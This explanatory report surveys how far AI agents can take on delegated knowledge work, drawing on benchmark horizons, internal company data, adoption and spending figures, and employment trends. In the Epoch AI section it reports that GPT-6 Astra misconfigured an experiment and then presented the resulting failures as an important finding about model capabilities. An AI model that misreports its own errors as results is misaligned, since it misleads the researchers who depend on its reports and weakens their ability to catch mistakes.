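| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a success is a task that the agent completed without human intervention, and the hours are estimates of human effort. If a researcher answers a question halfway through and then gets the right result, the task doesn't count as a success. The rates therefore measure how often someone could have left the agent alone, and they understate how often a researcher got something useful.

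OpenAI published its first report on the subject in September, and Fortune (2026) noted that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Fortune describes those hours as time the agents took, whereas the November figures use human time, so it would be wrong to combine the two.

A researcher's request also doesn't come with hidden tests, so some outcomes are unclear. In September, OpenAI left these out of its success charts, as The Rundown AI pointed out. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 40 and leave 20 in doubt. A chart without the doubtful cases would show 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. If OpenAI did the same in November, the 46% is also uncertain, by an amount that depends on how many outcomes were unclear.

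The doubling since March may not come entirely from better models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The change could equally have hidden some progress if researchers began giving agents harder work.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, interprets the gap as a sign that agents struggle with core software engineering. The tasks may also differ in length, which would explain part of the gap.

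The 25% doesn't fit a simple division between coding, where agents do well, and everything else, where they don't. Writing serving code is programming, and a computer can test much of it, but the code has to be fast, fit a company's own machines and keep working for a very large number of users. Monitoring a training run is more like watching a gauge. How much an agent needs to know about systems that only the company has may be a better dividing line. That would also fit the 38.8% that Claude Fable 5.1 scored on private company code in the Real-SWE benchmark.

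OpenAI found that its models do worse on these requests than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### Designing an evaluation and judging an argument

METR tested judgment more directly in its November update. Besides the longer programming tasks that gave horizons of about a working week, Kinniment and colleagues gave models open-ended tasks that matter for automating AI research. One was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. Another was to score philosophical arguments.

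METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Their trouble with scoring could easily contribute to the poor designs. Someone designing an evaluation discards most ideas before writing one up, and a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will have trouble choosing which idea to keep. More time wouldn't necessarily help, because the model would have the same trouble judging its later ideas.

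METR did see progress, rating the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This may still be consistent with the finding that no design was useful, since a design can be competent but not worth running, perhaps because it repeats an existing test. The ratings also depend heavily on where METR sets the bar.

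Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on work like this will remain hard to establish. No automatic test can pass or fail an evaluation design, so an expert has to read it, and experts are slow and may disagree. Researchers also can't convert a shift from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into a doubling time. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. The results did not surprise him, and he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

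People who use agents for research every day make similar complaints. The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. But they also said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of its AI research were becoming automated while people remained involved.

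### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on the tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Each task has a rubric of the requirements that staff would apply to a colleague's work, and the score is the share of requirements met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

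In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores of six models, at 65% each. Epoch AI would have rejected all of that work or sent it back for revision. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they did 65% of the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

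In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models and set their token limits too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The experiment's code had worked as written, so an ordinary software test might well have passed it. To catch the mistake, somebody had to find the result suspicious and look for the cause.

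In the design task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a graph crowded with too much information, while a designer at Epoch AI made a clean, simple chart. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required picking up a pattern from examples or using judgment.

A model could score far above 65% and still fail most tasks. If a rubric had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 20 only about 12% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could improve a great deal before Epoch AI's staff could stop checking its work. Once a model passes that point, the change is sudden. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch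 AI now partly automates it.

The test is limited as evidence about office work in general. It covers one small research organisation, whose staff both set the standard and did the grading. They may be stricter than an ordinary employer, and they know what AI-written work tends to look like. Still, a more lenient employer would also have objected to GPT-6 Astra presenting a setup error in its pilot experiment as a finding.

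### Seven simulated businesses

Epoch AI's tasks combine unclear standards with unfamiliar work, so they can't show which causes more trouble. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standards clear but uses unfamiliar work. Its benchmark has 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings: finance, field maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing. The agent is given written procedures and uses tools to look up records and carry out operations. A program then checks the final state of the simulated business.

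A generator builds each task from modules, such as checking a set of records or preparing a delivery. It connects them so that one module needs the output of another or competes with it for the same resource. In some tasks, information changes and the agent has to redo earlier work. A simple rule-following program completes every task first, which proves that the task is possible. Liu and colleagues measure the size of a task by the tokens in that program's tool calls and their results. Sizes range from about 64,000 to a million tokens. The agent may make as many tool calls as the program did, plus an allowance for mistakes.

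| Model | Tasks completed, 64,000 tokens | Tasks completed, 256,000 tokens | Tasks completed, 1 million tokens | Separate goals met, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% | 22.9% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 43.8% | 26.2% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 44.3% | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 34.1% |

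These models weren't the strongest available in late 2026, so their scores don't show the limit of what agents can do. The ranking is more informative, because GPT-5.6 Sol came last at completing whole tasks of every size, although it passed many of the hidden tests when Lyu and colleagues had it rebuild programs. In the largest finance tasks, it met 86% of the separate goals but completed no task in full.

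Long tasks were hard, but not as hard as a constant failure rate would imply. Under Ord's rule, a task 16 times as long would reduce Grok's success rate from 90% to about 19%, but its actual rate was 52%. The comparison is loose because task length here is measured in tokens, not human hours, but it agrees with Hamilton's finding that success falls more slowly on long tasks than the rule predicts.

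Many agents stopped too soon. On the largest tasks, 54% of the failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of their allotted tool calls, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. Coding agents stop early too, but one that runs the tests gets a list of failures. In SkillHorizon, the agent has to keep track of which orders or deliveries it hasn't dealt with.

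Other failures came from the connections between modules. In the social media setting, agents ran the supplied scripts correctly, but the next step sometimes rejected the results because they didn't meet its conditions. The rejection rate for such submissions rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. Most rejections concerned the past records the agent had used or the current load on an audience.

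The setting mattered at least as much as the model. Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen each completed more than half of the work on the largest tasks in social media and documentation, but no model completed any of the largest tasks in research or manufacturing. A program graded the work in all seven settings, so automatic checking alone doesn't make a job suitable for an agent. The number of earlier results the agent has to keep valid at once seems to matter just as much.

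The Remote Labor Index, one of two well-known benchmarks that use real professional work, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. In early results cited in a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional quality, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the percentages are too old to describe current agents, but the reasons for failure closely resemble those Epoch AI gives.

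OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, asks professionals to compare AI and human versions of work products from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. This test is easier than the Remote Labor Index because the AI gets a complete brief and only has to match one person's attempt, whereas on the index a freelance client has to be willing to accept the whole project. A model could therefore do well on GDPval and still complete few projects on the index.

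### Ramez Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam tried to quantify the difference between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate the length of the tasks that agents can do in practice. He relies on OpenAI's November report and on data Google published about its Gemini 4 Argon model, both of which describe how agents did on work inside the companies.

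Naam compares horizons at 80% success. METR hadn't measured all the models involved, so Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Naam then converts the ECI score into the horizon that METR would be expected to find, and divides that by the horizon from the company's real work to get the ratio.

| METR-style horizon used in the comparison, at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's real work | Compared with Google's real work |
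|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the company's own model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

By this calculation, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes on OpenAI's real work and 9 minutes on Google's. Naam also compares the companies' data with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and finds that its original forecast was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

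The first row of the table is the fairer comparison because it uses the same model on both sides. Part of the gap in the second row may exist only because another company had a better model. Naam lists this as one of three objections readers had raised, since Anthropic's models might be well ahead and the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

METR's November measurements give another reason to doubt the second row. They put the 50% horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, or 40 hours. If the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of that, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be 4 to 10 hours, far below 26.7 hours. If the ratio of 33 is based on the same 12 minutes, it implies about 6.6 hours, which is within that range.

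### Twelve minutes and two hours

OpenAI's published rates can test the other side of the ratio. Two points determine METR's curve, and the rates for the two ranges of task length provide them if each range is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Horizon on OpenAI's real requests, from METR's type of curve | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
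| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 16 minutes is close to the 12 in Naam's comparison, so that figure is a reasonable reading of what OpenAI found. At 50% success the gap is smaller, but a working week is still about 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes.

The table also shows how people can look at the same data and disagree about the pace of progress, depending on whether they use the 80% or the 50% horizon. Naam says that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changes in seven months, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling but faster than the seven-month doubling that first made METR's chart famous.

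The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% ones. No rate in the OpenAI data used here is above 46%, so the curve has to be extended far beyond the data to reach 80%, and a small error in its slope changes the result a lot. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would be 2 hours 21 minutes, almost the same as before. The 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done slightly worse. Data on shorter tasks would help make the 80% estimates more reliable.

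Another objection on Naam's list is that some requests may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a machine it can't reach, or to confirm a false idea. METR's tasks have solutions, and METR tries to remove broken ones. METR points out that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, every model's 99% horizon is zero. Similarly, if one request in five is impossible, every model's 80% horizon is zero. Counting only the possible requests in that case would lengthen OpenAI's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 and reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12.

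The hours may not be equivalent either. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates probably describe a researcher who already knows the company's code. If a newcomer would take three times as long, OpenAI's horizons would be three times as long in METR's hours. If one request in five were also impossible, the ratio would fall to about 4. Both assumptions are guesses, chosen only to show how much the ratio depends on things nobody has measured.

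A third difference supports Naam's view. METR's agents have to attempt every task in the collection, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate and presumably keep the jobs that agents are least likely to complete. Agents would probably succeed less often on a random sample of the researchers' work. So there is good evidence that agents do much worse on real requests than on METR's tasks, but 33 is not a reliable estimate of how much worse.

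The main counterargument is that a gap of this kind delays progress without stopping it. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that in METR's original study, agents did worse on tasks that METR rated as messier, but improved on them at a similar rate. None of the tasks was as messy as original research, so the finding supports Todd's argument more strongly for difficult programming than for METR's evaluation designs. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design doesn't justify the importance people attach to it. That criticism would also apply to a comparison between its easier and harder tasks.

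Agents have improved quickly on real requests at OpenAI, and Anthropic has reported a steeper rise by a different measure. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, and agents can't be relied on to judge their own work, which is a reason to trust the upward trend more than the exact percentages.

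If the gap stayed at 33-fold while METR's horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given length of real task about 18 months after they reached it on METR's collection. On OpenAI's figures, however, the gap is widening. Horizons on real tasks have grown more slowly than METR's at 50% success and, as far as anyone can tell from success rates below 50%, much more slowly at 80%, the level that matters more to a company hoping to stop checking every result.

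## What delegation has done to knowledge work so far

An agent can save a programmer four hours without giving the employer more to sell or a reason to employ fewer people. Before the saved time affects output or jobs, staff have to use agents for substantial work, that work has to end up in finished products, and the employer has to change its spending or hiring. There is good evidence that people delegate far more than they did in 2025, but the evidence gets weaker at each later step.

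### Who delegates, and how much

Much of what outsiders know about adoption comes from OpenAI's records of Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than 5 million weekly users in early June. About a fifth were knowledge workers other than developers, a group that was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

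Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to label users by the kind of request they sent most often, so a lawyer who mostly builds small programs counts as a developer. The labels seem reasonable on the whole. In a small check on OpenAI staff, the classifier labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales employees as general knowledge workers.

The next table gives figures from the same study for June 2026. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a recurring job.

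| | Individual accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex share of all text written by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows differ so much because agents write far more text than chatbots do. The average engineer in a customer organisation got 26.8% of their AI text from Codex, but engineers as a group got 88.3% of theirs from it. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Agents can therefore write most of a company's AI text even if most of its employees have never used an agent.

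People also delegate larger tasks than they used to. Johnston and colleagues had a model read a sample of requests from individual accounts and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that the sample covered only 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had allowed OpenAI to train on their requests.

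A request for a day's work doesn't show that the agent completed the work. The share of users who make at least one such request also rises when people send more requests. If 1.5% of all requests were that long, someone who sent two in a month would have a 3% chance of sending at least one long request, and someone who sent 20 would have a 26% chance. Users have probably become more ambitious, but the twelvefold rise may exaggerate how much.

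The Next Web notes that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits when people use Codex. Two of the researchers work at universities, but OpenAI paid them as contractors, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's records. The study is still useful on the gap between OpenAI and everyone else, since a company that only wanted to advertise would have little reason to publish that fewer than 1% of individual users had tried Codex in the past month.

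### Agent hours and token bills at OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't limit its employees' use of AI, so its researchers show how far delegation can go when the user doesn't pay. Until June 2026, their agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays, or almost 25 hours of agent time, for every eight-hour workday of human labor. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work.

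These are total agent hours, so they don't mean that agents did three times as much work as people. Use is very uneven. On 11 June, according to Johnston and colleagues, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which takes at least three agents working day and night.

Spending has grown even faster than agent time. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the July median as $162 in *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes a similar pace. That pace can't last long, because a year of monthly doubling would turn $600 a day into about $2.5 million. In November, Udinmwen reported that some researchers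 were using up to $23,000 a day.

All these figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges its customers for tokens, which may be quite different from the company's own cost. A price-based measure also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they delegate no more work.

A programmer at $100 an hour, the rate in the earlier examples, costs $800 for an eight-hour day. Spending $600 a day on tokens would pay off only if it raised the value of that person's work by more than 75%. For a researcher who costs $4,000 a day, or about $1 million a year, a 15% improvement would be enough. With a daily bill of $7,000, even that researcher's work would have to improve by 175%. OpenAI may therefore have good reasons to accept bills that would make no sense at an ordinary company.

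OpenAI has some evidence that its researchers get more done. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. In one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, daily posts have fallen by more than half since January, according to 凤凰网. One team stopped holding its advice sessions. The fall in requests for help is more persuasive than the experiment count, because colleagues apparently no longer have to do work they used to do. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

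### More code, but not as much more software

Programming is the easiest place to look for an effect on output, because companies record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share that were later reversed didn't rise.

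That is a good result for the company, but its developers knew they were expected to double their pull requests, and they could do so partly by splitting large changes into small ones. Because the share of changes that were reversed stayed constant, the number of reversals also doubled, and that number leaves out faults nobody noticed.

In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Johnston and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the work, describe the human activities that come after coding as the bottleneck.

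One of those activities is deciding whether a change is good enough. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which maintainers of public software projects judged agents' solutions to repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the solutions had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half. A company that merges code as soon as the tests pass would have accepted all of them, so He and colleagues' result depends on how carefully the company's reviewers were still reading the code.

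### The half of the job that stays slow

If an agent makes part of a job faster, the rest of the job sets a limit on the gain. Suppose the agent speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *k*:

speedup of the whole job = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

When half the job becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. The table applies this to a change that takes a programmer ten hours. In the last column, the programmer needs two more hours for review because the code is unfamiliar.

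| | Without an agent | With an agent | With an agent and more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Specification, review and coordination | 5 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Speedup | | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

If an agent wrote the code a hundred times as fast, instead of ten, it would save only another 27 minutes. At ten times the speed, the other five hours of work already make up 91% of the job, so a company would gain much more by improving how it specifies and reviews work.

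Applying the same formula in reverse to the results from Demirer and colleagues gives an estimate of how much of the work behind a release is coding. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding. If that led to 1.3 times as many releases, coding would account for about 36% of the work. The estimate is rough because the 180% is the top of a range and releases differ in size, but it is believable, since software developers spend much of their time in meetings and reading other people's code.

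Review can also limit a team's output even when every member works faster. If developers propose eight changes a day and reviewers can handle ten, the team finishes all eight. If agents then double the number of proposals to 16, the team finishes ten a day, a gain of 25%, and the queue grows by six. After 20 working days, 120 changes are waiting, and many of them no longer fit the current version of the code. Agents can do some of the reviewing, but somebody then has to decide how far to trust their approval.

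Other departments also have to keep up, since a new feature may need legal approval, a price, a translated manual and a sales team that understands it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the parts of research that are hardest to automate, and it expects those parts to become the important bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit, since an agent that designs an experiment in a minute may still wait days for the chips to run it.

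Demand is a separate limit that faster work doesn't remove. The shop owner whose invoice program works again doesn't need another one. If releases rose by 30% and total downloads stayed the same, average downloads per release would fall by 23%. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, downloads may therefore have lagged behind releases because the additional software was worse, or because people already had most of the software they wanted.

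The limit is looser if people shift towards work that now takes less time. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase plausibly means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher at Anthropic can do.

In a textbook version of such assumptions, output rises with the amount of code raised to a power equal to coding's share of the value of the work. With a share of one half, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much output, because people use the extra code to replace some of the slower work. With a share of a quarter, output rises only 1.7 times. Output more than doubles only if the share is above a third. Under the same formula, the figures from Demirer and colleagues imply a share of about a quarter,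 so Kwa's conclusion probably requires coding to matter more in AI research than in ordinary software. That is plausible, since researchers can turn extra code directly into extra experiments. But the eightfold rise measures the amount of code, and agents are known to write more than a job needs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether this activity speeds up the final product comes from METR's study of Anthropic, where the product is a better model. Between August and October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

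METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because models did much worse when METR asked them to design evaluations.

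The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

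The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks this interpretation is no longer possible once the internal models are included.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Making half a job ten times as fast would give the same speedup. The comparison is loose, because benchmark scores don't rise in step with hours of research, but it shows that AI could have had this effect while people still did half of Anthropic's research at their old speed.

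Readers can check only part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include an analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is the most unfortunate loss for anyone who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue.

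The Anthropic finding is compatible with the modest rise in software releases, because the effect of delegation can differ between companies. Anthropic has three advantages that most companies lack: its staff build the tools they use, their work is largely code and experiments, and a better model is immediately useful to them.

### Company budgets

Early in 2026, some companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible and published rankings of the heaviest users. Employees responded with "tokenmaxxing", running up token use with little regard for the results. 凤凰网 reports that by the summer more companies had found that the productivity gains might not justify the bill, and that some, including Meta and Amazon, then pulled back. ITPro links the rising costs to tokenmaxxing and to developers' switch from fixed fees to charging for use.

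Under the new pricing, the customer pays for every token a runaway agent wastes, a risk the developer used to bear. Rankings of heavy users add to the waste, since some people use tokens only to climb the ranking. This also makes token counts weaker evidence of adoption.

Uneven use makes budgeting hard. If 100 researchers spent as OpenAI's did in August, ten would spend at least $7,000 a day each and another 40 at least $600, for a total of at least $94,000 a day. Multiplying the median of $600 by 100 would give a forecast of only $60,000.

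A cap of $1,000 a day for each person would not affect the typical user but would cut the ten heaviest users' spending by at least 86%. Whether the cap is sensible depends on whether those ten have learned to direct a team of agents or have left agents running by mistake. A manager can tell only by looking at the cost per successful task, and for most office work nobody records which tasks succeed.

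### Missing jobs and shrinking call centres

Even a large gain in output per worker doesn't determine what happens to employment. If people can do 1.8 times as much, a company can produce the same amount with 44% fewer of them, or keep everyone if customers want 80% more of what it makes. Economists therefore have to look at employment directly. So far they have found changes that AI could explain, but they haven't been able to show that AI caused them.

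White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). There are now 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

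One would expect hiring to slow if managers found that their existing staff could handle more work. Hiring also slows when borrowing becomes expensive or when companies have hired too many people during a boom, and both were true in 2023. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

The timing is a stronger reason not to blame agents for the decline, which began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and no agent could work alone for an hour. Even in June 2026, fewer than one in five active users in OpenAI's customer organisations had used Codex in the previous four weeks, though some employees used other companies' agents. Delegated runs can't have started the decline, but they could have contributed to its later part, and ordinary chatbots could have contributed sooner.

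Call centres are a narrower case with a clearer link to AI. Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

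Chatbots answer the same kind of questions as call centre staff, so AI is a more plausible cause of job losses here than in white-collar work as a whole. But companies have also been moving call centre work to cheaper countries for decades. The Philippine industry association puts the number of workers added in 2025 at about 60,000, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). If jobs are moving from rich countries to the Philippines, some of the early decline might have happened without AI. Most call centre work also consists of short conversations, so it is weak evidence about agents that run for hours.

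The effect probably differs between jobs. Johnston and colleagues cite research on job advertisements in which employers asked for fewer people and simpler skills in occupations that AI can largely automate, but more people and more complex skills in occupations where people work alongside AI. A total such as 1.5 million missing jobs could hide both changes.

### Replacement, supervision or slow change

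People who expect agents to replace whole jobs mostly argue from the speed of progress, and AI research is their main example. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By OpenAI's measurements, its agents still fail to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so the system needs a lot of supervision.

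The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

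Other forecasts from the same month give similar dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead a majority by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year.

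These forecasts are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, and Cotra and Todd also rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's index overstates its recent progress, all of the forecasts are probably too early. Kwa's simpler model, published in February 2026 before most of this evidence existed, predicted 99% automation of AI research by around 2032.

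The bottleneck formula gives some support to both sides. As long as people do 10% of a job at their old speed, the whole job can become at most ten times as fast. Once agents do that 10% too, the limit disappears. A job could change slowly for years and then quite suddenly no longer need people. Forecasters who expect replacement think agents will soon take over the remaining work, while sceptics think it requires the judgment that agents have shown the least sign of acquiring.

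In a second view of the future, people keep their jobs but spend their days directing agents. This has already begun at OpenAI, where 28.6% of Codex users there had five or more agents working at once at some point during one week in June. In customer organisations, two-thirds of users never had more than one agent working at a time.

How many agents one person can direct depends on how long they work before they need attention. If each agent runs for an hour and then needs 15 minutes from its supervisor, one person can keep five of them busy. With three-hour runs, the number rises to 13 if checking the results still takes 15 minutes, but stays at five if checking also takes three times as long. Supervising also takes skill. Johnston and colleagues cite research suggesting that delegation makes expertise in the subject more valuable, which would favour experienced staff and could leave beginners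 with fewer tasks to learn from.

People who expect slow change point to the history of electric power. Johnston and colleagues, citing a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David, describe how factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else where it was. The big gains came only after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. An office that uses an agent to write the same weekly report faster may be making the same mistake. Johnston and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved people time but showed little sign of changing which tasks they did.

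Rebuilding an office routine costs much less than rebuilding a factory, so the delay could be far shorter this time. OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI-generated text, and within another month about 75%. But these teams had unlimited tokens, training sessions and colleagues who had built the tool. The figures also measure only how much text Codex produced, not how much legal or recruiting work got done.
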